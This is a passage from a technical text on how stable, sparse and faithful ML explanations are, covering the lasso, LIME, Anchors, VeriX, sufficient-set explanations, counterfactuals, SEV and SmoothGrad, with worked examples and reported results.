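Without averaging, the scores can change a lot. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified images and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. But for all three attribution methods tested, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change had less than 30% in common on average (a Jaccard overlap of less than 0.18). This is still well above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 pixels from an image of 50,000 would have about 2% in common.

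Much of this loss probably comes from near-ties. When tens of thousands of scores are ranked, the 1,000th and 1,001st will almost always be close. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact, although small areas were sensitive. A reader who looks at the whole map might not notice a change that removes most of the top-1,000 list.

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes that would disrupt the heatmap while preserving the prediction, and these reduced the overlap far more than random noise did. In a picture of a truck, one such change moved the high scores onto a cloud above the truck. They also tested explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. After a deliberate change of the same size, an average of only two of the top five images remained on the list.

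They explain the effect with the model's curvature. Some attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. If the input moves by a small vector $\delta$, the gradient moves by roughly

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$ and gets the same gradient everywhere. In a curved model with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. Smaller images were indeed more stable in their experiments, though the comparison isn't clean, because they used a different network and a list of 100 pixels instead of 1,000.

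Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly shows the model's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because the model's sensitivity changed, so the difference doesn't mean that the attribution methods are wrong.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that common robustness metrics count changes in the model's behaviour as faults of the attribution method. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. A metric that includes these images penalises the attribution method for explanations that should have changed. Discarding the misclassified images may not solve the problem, because the model may be far less certain about the remaining ones.

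An alternative metric compares the explanations of two images only if the images have similar pixels and the network gives them similar outputs. The tests covered three image datasets, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On CIFAR-10, a standard sensitivity metric ranked integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods, as the least stable on the well-trained network and the fourth most stable on the badly trained one. The new metric ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

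That consistency is encouraging but weak evidence, since alphabetical order would be just as consistent. The requirement of similar outputs is also loose. In their sample images, the predicted class's raw score can differ by up to 5, which multiplies the odds of that class by about 148 if the other scores stay the same. Even a metric that required identical outputs would penalise the difference between Ann's and Ben's explanations, although that difference is warranted.

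### Near-copies

When two features are almost copies of each other, a sparse method may need only one of them, and tiny differences in the data can determine which. The lasso is the standard example. It chooses weights $\beta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| ,$$

where $y_i$ is the output to imitate for example $i$ and a larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to zero.

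A surrogate might have two features, monthly income and annual income, both scaled to mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.99. In one sample, monthly income has a correlation of 0.70 with the output and annual income has 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso gives monthly income a weight of 0.60 and annual income zero. If the correlations with the output swap in the next sample, the weights swap too. With 200 examples, the difference between these two correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, so sampling noise alone can easily reverse their order.

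The two surrogates share no features, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.99, so the list changes completely while surrogate error barely changes. However, when a near-tie is between unrelated features, such as two that each contribute about 0.3 to the output, a list that switches from one to the other gives the reader different information and omits a real contribution each time.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Suppose two identical features must have a total weight of B. The lasso's penalty is the same for any split between them, but the sum of squares is $B^2$ if one feature has all the weight and only $B^2/2$ if each has half. In the income example, adding $\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$ with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ gives weights of 0.25 and 0.23. Reversing the correlations only swaps the two weights.

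This makes the weights much more stable, but the explanation now uses two entries for effectively one piece of information. The total weight also shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48, which may increase the surrogate error. If the budget allows only one feature, someone has to choose between two near-copies with almost equal weights, 0.25 and 0.23.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The strongest general claim about this conflict comes from a theorem about learning algorithms. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove that an algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable, under narrow definitions of both terms.

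The proof relies on a sparse algorithm's ability to discard redundant features. If two features are identical in the training data, some optimal solution must give weight to only one of them. Ridge regression, which penalises only squared weights, lacks this property because it always divides the weight equally between the two.

Uniform stability measures how much one training example can matter. A learner trained on $m$ examples has a stability bound $\beta_m$ if

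$$|\,\ell(L_S, z) - \ell(L_{S\setminus i}, z)\,| \le \beta_m$$

for every training set $S$, every example $i$ in it and every test point $z$. Here $L_S$ is the model learned from $S$, $L_{S\setminus i}$ is the model learned without example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Ridge regression has a bound that shrinks like $1/m$. Statisticians want the bound to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$, because they can then guarantee that performance on the training data carries over to new data.

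The same three authors had already given the proof for the lasso in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). A version with one feature shows how it works:

1. Suppose the lasso gives feature $a$ a weight of 2.9. Add an exact copy, $a'$.
2. Add one training example with $a = 0$, $a' = 1$ and a label of 0. The weights (2.9, 0) are optimal, because they predict 0 for the new example and no other weights can fit the rest at a lower cost.
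3. Remove that example. The weights (0, 2.9) are now just as good, because the two features are identical in all the remaining data.
4. Test both solutions on the removed example. The first predicts 0, with no error. The second predicts 2.9.

One example changed the error by 2.9, and would do so whether the training set had ten examples or ten million. The full proof starts from the data and test point that give the lasso its largest possible error on a point labelled zero. It then copies every feature, so the lasso's stability bound on the doubled problem is at least that largest error, which doesn't shrink with more data. A fixed rule for ties, such as always using the first copy, doesn't prevent this, because the extra example can have $a = 1$ and $a' = 0$ instead.

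This theorem concerns a learner's loss after its training data changes, so it doesn't apply to input stability, where the model stays fixed and the input changes. It depends on whether an algorithm can discard a redundant feature, not on the number of features kept, k, so it doesn't establish whether three features are less stable than ten. Calculating Shapley values for all features and keeping the top three doesn't involve a sparse learner in this sense, so the gap rule applies instead.

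The theorem's closest match is the rerun stability of a sparse surrogate, with the inputs used to fit the surrogate as the training data. Even there, the theorem is about changes in the loss rather than changes in the list. The proof uses a test point where the two copies disagree. If the copies always agree in practice, the two solutions make identical predictions and the loss never changes, even though their lists share no features. The construction in the proof is therefore more informative about explanations than the theorem itself.

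It is also a worst case, and sparse methods can behave well on favourable data. *Stability and Risk Bounds of Iterative Hard Thresholding* (2022) uses uniform stability to analyse a method that repeatedly keeps only the k largest weights. Under extra conditions, including strong enough signals in the data, it derives a bound on excess error that shrinks roughly like $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of examples.

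The earlier paper also contains a result that seems to point the other way. *Robust Regression and Lasso* shows that the lasso, with the unsquared error $\|b - Ax\|_2$, solves a robust optimisation problem. Let $A$ be the table of feature values, $b$ the outputs and $x$ the weights. Now suppose an adversary may shift each feature's column of values by any vector $\delta_j$ of length at most $c$. The worst the adversary can do is to line up every shift with the existing error, which gives

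$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le c}\Big\|b - Ax - \sum_j x_j\delta_j\Big\|_2 = \|b - Ax\|_2 + c\sum_j |x_j| .$$

The right-hand side is the lasso's objective. This view also explains why some weights are zero, since a feature gets no weight if some permitted shift would make it useless. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) concludes that sparsity is a consequence of robustness.

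The lasso is therefore both robust and unstable, because the two properties concern different errors. Robustness limits the total error on the training data when the feature values are noisy, while instability concerns how the error at a new point changes when one training example is removed. Neither result guarantees that the lasso will select the same features on another run.

### LIME from one run to the next

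A new random seed gives LIME a new set of altered inputs, and so new training data for its surrogate. In the earlier example, the correlation between the presence of different words in those inputs was only about 1/3, far below the 0.99 of a near-copy. Most of LIME's instability between runs therefore probably comes from noisy scores near the cutoff.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, describe a trade-off between rerun stability and what they call adherence, which is how closely the surrogate matches the model near the input. One can see why from the neighbourhood width $\sigma$. A narrow neighbourhood follows the model's local shape more closely, but it gives most of the random variants almost no weight. Suppose an input has ten features, each variant keeps each feature with probability one half, and the squared distance is the number of features removed. A standard formula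 for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ with $w$ for the weights, gives the number of equally weighted variants that would be about as informative. With 5,000 variants:

| Width σ | Effective number of variants |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4,300 |
| 1 | about 720 |
| 0.5 | about 7 |

At a width of 0.5, LIME is in effect estimating ten weights from seven variants, so the list will vary widely between runs. Visani and colleagues propose choosing the most stable setting that still meets a level of adherence chosen by the user. In *Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (2022), Visani and others measured repeated runs with two indices, one for whether LIME selects the same features and one for whether it gives them similar coefficients. Separate indices are useful because a near-tie can change which features are selected while the coefficients hardly change.

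Drawing more variants improves stability without widening the neighbourhood. The number of samples needed follows from the square-root law. The true Shapley value of Ann's income is 0.1 higher than that of her guarantor, but 38% of runs with ten random orders rank the guarantor first. With 100 orders that falls to about 4%, and with 1,000 to less than one in a million. A gap of 0.01 with the same amount of noise would need 100 times as many orders for the same reliability. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many variants are needed for a reliable selection. No such test can resolve an exact tie, because there is no difference to detect.

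*Green LIME* (2025) tries to make better use of each model call by choosing the variants with methods from experimental design instead of at random. *DLIME* (2019) removes the randomness altogether. It groups the existing data into clusters, finds the cluster relevant to the input and fits a linear model to that cluster. On three medical datasets, its repeated explanations had higher Jaccard overlap than LIME's.

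But DLIME is deterministic, so it is guaranteed to win a comparison of stability across repeated runs. Fixing LIME's random seed would also produce identical lists every time, without making the chosen features any more trustworthy. A harder test for DLIME would be to collect a new set of patients, form the clusters again and check whether the explanation stays the same. The fidelity of its explanation also depends on how close the patient is to the others in the cluster.

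### What more stable lists cost

Averaging is another way to make scores more stable, but it may reduce fidelity. In experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, in the sense of correctness. They measured correctness by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checking whether the drop in output matched the groups' total scores. Integrated gradients had higher fidelity than SmoothGrad but was less stable. They leave open whether there is a real trade-off between fidelity and stability.

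Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, repeats a sparse method on many random subsamples of the data and lists the features that the method selected in, say, at least half of the repeats. This removes features that were selected by chance, but it requires many more fits. It works badly when features are near-copies of each other, because the selections are divided among them. If ten near-copies carry the strongest signal and the lasso picks one of them in each repeat, each is selected in about 10% of the repeats. A weak but unique feature might be selected in 60%. The final list then very consistently includes the weak feature and omits the strong signal.

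Reporting interchangeable features together avoids splitting the vote between them. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four features in two redundant pairs, $X_1$ with $X_2$ and $X_3$ with $X_4$. A good model needs one feature from each pair, so four two-feature models are equally reasonable. The paper proposes reporting several stable models and identifying which features can substitute for one another. Listing every model soon becomes impractical, since five such pairs allow 32 of them. Listing the five pairs is shorter, but it still names ten features, so it fits a budget of five only if we count pairs rather than features.

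Grouping can also make an explanation less correct. "Monthly or annual income" is a fair entry when the data can't be used to tell the two apart, but the bank's model might use only monthly income, which would make half of the entry false. We could check by changing one of the two and running the model again, but the applicant's monthly and annual incomes would then disagree, and this would be an unnatural input, like those created by blanking features.

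## The smallest explanation that still guarantees the prediction

Vidal and Schiffer's method for tree ensembles fixes the fidelity and sets no limit on size, so the result is as large as that fidelity requires. The same approach works for explaining a single prediction.

The kind of fidelity fixed here is sufficiency, in a stricter sense than the sufficiency gap. That measure sets the unlisted features to one blank value, whereas here they may take any values at all. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, a set of features $S$ is sufficient if

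$$f(z) = f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S .$$

Ann's income is a sufficient set on its own. An applicant with an income scores at least 0.7 whatever the other three facts are, and the bank lends at 0.5. This explanation has one entry instead of the four in Ann's attribution. It guarantees only the decision, not the score, which could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.0.

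A sufficient set is minimal if, after removing any feature, the remaining ones no longer guarantee the prediction. Ann's guarantor alone is also a minimal sufficient set, so her loan prediction has two equally short explanations that share no features.

### A vote among three

A majority vote is a simple example of how guaranteeing a prediction can require a larger explanation. Suppose a model outputs the majority value of three binary features, all of which are 1. Fixing any two of them at 1 guarantees that the output stays 1. Fixing only one doesn't, but if the other two are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output changes only when both are 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

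Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues define this relaxed version in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019). A set is δ-relevant if, with the listed features fixed and the others drawn at random, the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ. For the vote:

| Features fixed | Probability that the output stays 1 | Number of such sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
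| 1 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

Accepting a 75% probability instead of certainty therefore halves the size of the explanation. The reduction can be much larger with more features. In a unanimous vote of 101, an explanation needs 51 of the votes to guarantee the outcome, but only 16 to make it 95% likely.

The right-hand column shows that a minimal explanation need not be unique. All three pairs guarantee the output, so they have equal fidelity. A search that chooses among them at random will return a different pair on two reruns out of three, and any two different pairs have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. At 75% certainty, each minimal explanation is a single feature, so two different explanations have no overlap. The vote of 101 has about $2\times10^{29}$ minimal sufficient sets.

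Reporting only one of several smallest explanations can hide evidence of bias. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has an income or is a man. For a man with an income, "income" guarantees approval, and a woman with an income would also be approved. But "man" is also sufficient, which shows that the bank discriminates by sex among applicants without an income. Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), which defines sufficient, necessary and complete reasons for a decision, makes the general point that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased.

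Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but under the relaxed definition, adding a feature to a δ-relevant set can make it no longer δ-relevant. If the votes are 1, 1 and 0, the majority output is 1, and fixing only the first vote keeps it at 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing the third vote as well lowers the probability to 1/2, because that vote is 0.

### Anchors

The best-known method built on the relaxed version is Anchors (2018), from the same team as LIME. Its explanations are rules such as "if the applicant has a steady income, the bank lends". A rule's precision is the probability that the model gives the same prediction when the rule's conditions hold, so it corresponds to δ. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet those conditions. Anchors looks for a rule with high coverage among those that reach a chosen precision.

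With the sixteen possible applicants equally likely, some candidate rules for Ann are:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% |
| Clean record | 75% | 50% |
| Steady income | 100% | 50% |
| Steady income and clean record | 100% | 25% |

Each added condition can only reduce coverage, so a needlessly long rule applies to fewer people. Coverage can also affect input stability. The income rule is a valid explanation for all eight applicants with an income, so someone who wanted consistency could give it to all of them. But Anchors searches separately for each input and may well give two similar applicants different rules.

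Anchors estimates precision from samples, so it can't guarantee that an explanation preserves the prediction. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested how often its explanations fail. For 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 traffic signs from GTSRB, they kept the pixels Anchors selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images. After ten replacements per image, 85% of the digit explanations and 72% of the sign explanations had preserved the prediction every time. After 1,000, the figures were 37% and 15%.

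This result makes Anchors look worse than it is. A rule with a precision of exactly 95% would hold through ten independent replacements only 60% of the time, and through 1,000 practically never. The 37% of digit explanations that held must have had very high precision. The experiment does show that a rule that nearly always holds is not a guarantee, and that a user who needs a guarantee shouldn't rely on samples.

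### Guarantees within a radius

VeriX provides a real guarantee, but a more limited one. The unlisted pixels may not take any value whatsoever, only values within a radius ε of their original ones:

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{whenever } z_S = x_S \text{ and } |z_i - x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i\notin S .$$

VeriX finds a minimal set of pixels by going through them one at a time. For each pixel, it uses a neural-network verifier to check whether the prediction could change if this pixel and all those already discarded varied by up to ε. A verifier is a program that analyzes every input in a region at once instead of sampling some of them. If it proves that the prediction can't change, VeriX discards the pixel. Otherwise, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, together with the altered image that changes the prediction, if the verifier found one.

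The size depends heavily on the radius. A linear model shows why. Let the score be $m$ above the cut-off, and let feature $i$ have weight $w_i$. An adversary who moves every unlisted feature by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_{i\notin S}|w_i|$, so $S$ is sufficient when

$$\sum_{i\notin S}|w_i| \le \frac{m}{\varepsilon} .$$

Doubling the radius halves the total weight that may stay off the list. With ten features weighted 1 to 10, values between 0 and 1, and a score 1 above the cut-off, the smallest sufficient sets are:

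| Radius | Features in the smallest set |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 1 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in an image of a handwritten 0, though they show the result as a colour map without counts. At a radius of 1%, no combination of changes alters the prediction, so the explanation is empty. As the radius grows from 5% to 100%, more pixels have to stay fixed. They note that choosing a radius isn't easy, since too large a value puts nearly every pixel in the explanation and too small a value leaves none.

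An explanation's size therefore means little without its radius. In the main VeriX experiments, the average explanation had 181 of 784 pixels for the digits, at a radius of 5%, and 357 of 1,024 for the traffic signs, at a radius of only 0.5%. The traffic-sign explanations included about a third of the pixels, which is hardly compact, even though their guarantee held only for tiny changes. Anchors explanations were larger, at 495 pixels for the digits and 558 for the signs. But the replacement test for Anchors allowed far bigger changes than either radius, so the two methods' robustness figures aren't comparable.

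An explanation's size also depends on the order in which VeriX visits the pixels. It normally starts with those that affect the model's confidence least. With a random order, the average digit explanation had 294 pixels instead of 181, though the guarantee was the same. The fixed order makes VeriX repeatable, but its choice is still arbitrary, as with DLIME.

The successor system, VeriX+, improves the order further. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) rank pixels by how far the model's confidence could fall if each pixel's value changed within the radius. On one traffic-sign network, this cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 355 at the same radius. On a comparable digit network, the average fell only from 106 to 101, perhaps because the earlier explanations were already close to the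 smallest possible. The smaller explanations are still sufficient. The earlier ones contained extra pixels because the search had discarded others first.

The length of an explanation depends partly on the model and the input. VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels for digits that a normally trained network classified correctly and 399 for digits it got wrong. For a network trained to resist small malicious changes, which was about one percentage point less accurate, explanations of correctly classified digits averaged 128 pixels. These averages exclude images whose prediction no change within the radius could alter, which made up 4% of the correctly classified digits for the normal network and 52% for the resistant one. If those images are counted as having empty explanations, the averages for correctly classified digits fall to about 170 and 61 pixels. A model that is stable under small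 changes to its input can have much shorter guaranteed explanations.

### Minimal sets and the smallest set

A minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a model's score is the sum of separate contributions from five features and lies 1.0 above the cut-off. Within the radius, the contributions could fall by at most 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The prediction is guaranteed as long as the features left out of the explanation can lower the score by no more than 1.0 in total. A search that goes through the features in this order discards the first, then can't discard any other without exceeding 1.0, so it ends with a minimal set of four. Discarding the last three instead lowers the score by at most 0.9 and leaves a minimal set of two.

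A minimal set can shrink as the radius grows. If a larger radius increases all five possible falls by a fifth, the smallest set grows from two features to three. But the minimal set that the search finds shrinks from four features to three, because the search can no longer discard the first feature and discards the second and fourth instead.

Finding the smallest set is hard for two reasons. There are $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, more than a billion for 30 features, and checking one subset can require going through every combination of values of the features outside it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete, so no practical method can solve the problem exactly in general. Sampling makes checking much easier if borderline cases don't matter,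 but the search stays hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha>0$. Listing every feature is already within a factor of $d$, so this rules out nearly every useful guarantee. These are worst-case results, and the problem can be much easier for particular models.

Additive models like the one with five features are an example. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a small neural network turns each feature into a contribution and the output is the sum of the contributions. The paper's algorithm uses a verifier to bound how far each contribution could fall, sorts the features by that bound, and keeps the ones at the top, using a binary search to find the cut-off. The table compares the resulting sets with those from one-at-a-time deletion.

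| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, least sensitive features first | Deletion, arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

Every set in the table guarantees the prediction, but the sets differ in size by up to a factor of four. The algorithm was also faster than deletion on the first two datasets but slower on FICO.

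Explanations became even shorter when Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which take less computation. They averaged 2.7 features on Credit and 3.0 on FICO, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of them as sufficient. The samples had missed narrow dips in the contributions, so the explanations were short partly because the test was too easy to pass. A comparison of explanation lengths should therefore always include how each method checked sufficiency.

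### Training a network to give short reasons

Another approach changes the model. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient set remains intractable for neural networks with continuous inputs, and then train networks to output a set along with each prediction. The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}} .$$

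The first term is the usual prediction error. For the second, the network marks a set of features as sufficient, then receives the same input with the other features altered, and the term penalises any change in its prediction. The third term penalises the number of marked features. The weight ξ controls the trade-off between explanation length and sufficiency, a trade-off that LIME's hard limit on length doesn't allow.

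The size of the explanation depends heavily on how the unmarked features are changed. Bassan and colleagues tried blanking them, drawing them at random, and searching within a radius for the changes most likely to alter the prediction. On MNIST, the explanations needed 23.7% of the pixels with blanking, 1.4% with the search, and 0.65% with random values. They suggest that blanking produces images unlike the network's usual inputs.

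The main image experiments used the search and compared the trained networks with three methods applied to ordinary networks. In each cell, the first number is the share of pixels in the explanation, and the second is the share of explanations that remained sufficient under the search.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% |
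| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% |
| Trained to explain | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% |

On MNIST, the trained network does better on both measures, and its accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its explanations are about a fortieth as long as those from Anchors, but nearly one in five isn't sufficient, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs, accuracy fell by about 2 points. The search can miss changes that would alter the prediction, so passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is sufficient.

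On film reviews from IMDB, the networks trained with blanking gave longer and more reliable explanations than Anchors, whereas on the digits theirs were shorter. They marked 29% of the words in the reviews, and 98% of those sets were sufficient by that test, compared with 1% and 40% for Anchors. Accuracy fell by less than one point.

These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that training finds better explanations of the same model. The shortest sets may also explain very little. In the MNIST network trained with random values, 0.65% of an image is about five pixels. The network selects them using the whole image, and it has learned to classify what is left. It could in principle learn a code in which the positions of five pixels stand for a digit. The set would then pass every test of sufficiency, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the network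 recognised the digit.

### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation lists changes that would have led to a different prediction. Ann's shortest counterfactual has two changes, losing her income and losing her guarantor, while her smallest sufficient set has one feature. Every sufficient set must share a feature with every counterfactual, because otherwise the prediction could change while every feature in the sufficient set stayed fixed.

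The smallest change that flips a prediction is fragile because it only just reaches the cut-off. Suppose Carl applies to another bank, where the cut-off is 0.50 and his score is 0.43. Each extra thousand in annual income adds 0.02 to his score, so the smallest sufficient raise is 3,500, which takes him to exactly 0.50. If the bank then updates its model and his new score is 0.01 lower, it will refuse him even though he raised his income by the amount given in the explanation.

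The obvious remedy is a safety margin. To end up $M$ above the cut-off, Carl needs a raise of

$$\frac{0.07 + M}{0.02}\ \text{thousand}.$$

For a margin of 0.02, Carl needs to raise his income by 4,500, which protects him from any later drop of up to 0.02. The margin takes more effort, but the explanation still has only one entry. It may need more entries if there is a limit to how far one feature can move. For example, if Carl can't raise his income by more than 4,000, he needs a second change to achieve the same margin.

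Sparse counterfactuals are also more exposed to a change in the model's weights. Suppose $k$ features each have weight $w$, and retraining moves each weight by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. A total improvement of $\Delta$, spread evenly over the $k$ features, then comes with an uncertainty of

$$\frac{\sigma\Delta}{w\sqrt{k}} .$$

Spreading a counterfactual's change over four features halves the uncertainty of changing only one, so a one-feature counterfactual needs twice the margin for the same protection against retraining. This advantage is smaller if retraining tends to move all the weights together.

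Counterfactuals near the decision boundary can also be hard to understand. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Delaney and colleagues (2023) in which minimal changes produced examples that looked unnatural to people. When people wrote their own counterfactuals, they chose typical members of the other class, well away from the boundary.

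### Short explanations from models that use everything

Sun and colleagues base their measure, the sparse explanation value (SEV), on typical cases. It compares an input with a reference, such as the average of the cases with the opposite prediction. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the input's features that must switch to the reference's values to flip the prediction. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must switch to the input's values to produce the input's prediction. If the reference is an applicant with none of the four facts, Ann has an SEV⁻ of 2 and an SEV⁺ of 1.

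Their main claim is that a model's individual decisions can have short explanations even if the model isn't sparse. They trained three kinds of model on a German credit dataset, using up to all 20 features. The average SEV⁺ was between 1.0 and 1.1, and the average SEV⁻ was between 1.6 and 1.7. Following LIME or SHAP rankings is an inefficient way to flip a prediction. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it meant switching about half of the model's seven features on average. SEV isn't low for every model, though. On the FICO credit data, the average SEV⁻ was about 4.

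Sun and colleagues can also lower the values by adding a penalty during training. On Adult, a dataset for predicting incomes, a logistic regression with almost no zero coefficients had an average SEV⁺ of 2.30, and one with 88% zeros had 1.95. With the penalty, the average dropped to exactly 1 in a model with no zero coefficients, with a negligible loss of accuracy. This is good evidence against the assumption that short explanations require a short model.

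They call these explanations completely faithful, which is true in a narrow sense. The model does give the same prediction when the features in an SEV⁺ explanation keep their values and all the others take their reference values. The prediction is not guaranteed for other values, so the explanation is a sufficient set only with respect to a single baseline. VeriX's guarantee covers infinitely many alternatives, although all of them are close to the input.

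A low SEV⁺ may also say more about the reference than about the decision. For linear models, Sun and colleagues derive that the volume of inputs with an SEV⁺ of $k$, for any $k$ of at least 2, is proportional to

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}\left|\frac{g(\tilde x)}{\beta_j}\right| ,$$

where $g(\tilde x)$ is the reference's score relative to the cut-off and the $\beta_j$ are the weights of the $p$ features. Moving the reference halfway to the cut-off therefore shrinks this volume by a factor of $2^p$, or about a thousand for ten features. Training can make explanations shorter by placing the typical case close to the boundary, where almost any single feature will tip it over. Many one-feature explanations would then be equally valid, as in the majority vote, and a slight change in the reference could alter the list. Sun and colleagues do penalise a reference that comes too close to the boundary, but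 the margin they give as an example is only 0.05 in predicted probability.

SEV⁻ explanations have no such margin. The training penalty stops rewarding a change once the prediction has flipped, so the result may still lie just past the boundary. Their advantage is that each change moves a feature towards a typical value. According to DiCE, a rival counterfactual method, the model would stop predicting that one COMPAS defendant would reoffend if his juvenile crimes rose from one to five. The SEV⁻ explanation instead reduced his prior offences from two to one. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE result nonsensical. It is nonsensical as advice, but it may describe the model correctly, in which case it exposes a fault that the SEV⁻ explanation leaves out.

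## Image classifiers: sparser heatmaps and fewer prototypes

A sufficient set divides an image's pixels into those that must stay fixed and those that may change, while a heatmap gives every pixel a score. People don't read tens of thousands of scores one by one, so a compact heatmap is usually one that concentrates the scores in a few places.

### Thresholding and smoothing

Thresholding sets every score below a cut-off to zero. If the remaining pixels make up a share τ of the image and all get a score of 1, the Gini index of the map is 1 − τ. Keeping the top 10% of pixels therefore gives 0.9 for any image and any classifier, so the index depends only on the cut-off.

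Smoothing, such as SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the image, has a less predictable effect on sparsity. Suppose a tenth of the pixels belong to an object and have an average gradient of 3, the rest average 0, and each pixel's gradient varies across copies with a standard deviation of 1. The object has 29% of the total absolute score in the map from a single copy, but 75% in the average of 50 maps, because positive and negative noise in the background mostly cancels. If the method takes absolute values before averaging, the noise can't cancel and the object's share stays at 29%.

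### When smoothing helps

Averaging can make an explanation more stable without making it less faithful, even though it mixes in gradients from other inputs. For example, the model $f(x) = x + 0.02\sin(100x)$ is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, but its gradient swings between −1 and 3. The gradient is 3 at $x = 0$ and about −1 at $x = 0.03$. Averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 1.00 at both points, which is more stable and also predicts much better how the output changes if $x$ moves by 0.5.

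For the V-shaped model $f(x) = |x|$, the gradient at $x = 0.1$ is 1. Smoothing with the same amount of noise gives 0.95, which is close. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.08, which is incorrect, because nearly half of the noisy copies land on the other side of the V, where the gradient is $-1$.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, worked out conditions under which smoothing helps. They measure fidelity by changing the image and comparing the change in output that the map predicts with the actual change:

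$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average over } I \text{ of } \big[\,I\cdot E(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\big]^2 ,$$

where $E(x)$ is the map and $I$ is a change to the image, such as removing a random square. Low values are good.

They prove that the maximum sensitivity of a smoothed map is never higher than the average maximum sensitivity of the unsmoothed maps around it. This holds without further conditions. For infidelity they prove

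$$\text{infidelity after smoothing} \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity nearby before smoothing}.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to changes varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the error of the individual maps. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, so it is small when the maps' errors have opposite signs. The bound is informative only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, the bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average as long as averaging removes at least 40% of the squared error. The rippled line easily meets these conditions, but the V with wide noise does not, because the model responds differently on the two sides.

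Yeh and colleagues then measured both properties on three image datasets, after multiplying each map by the image. Each table cell gives the values before and after smoothing.

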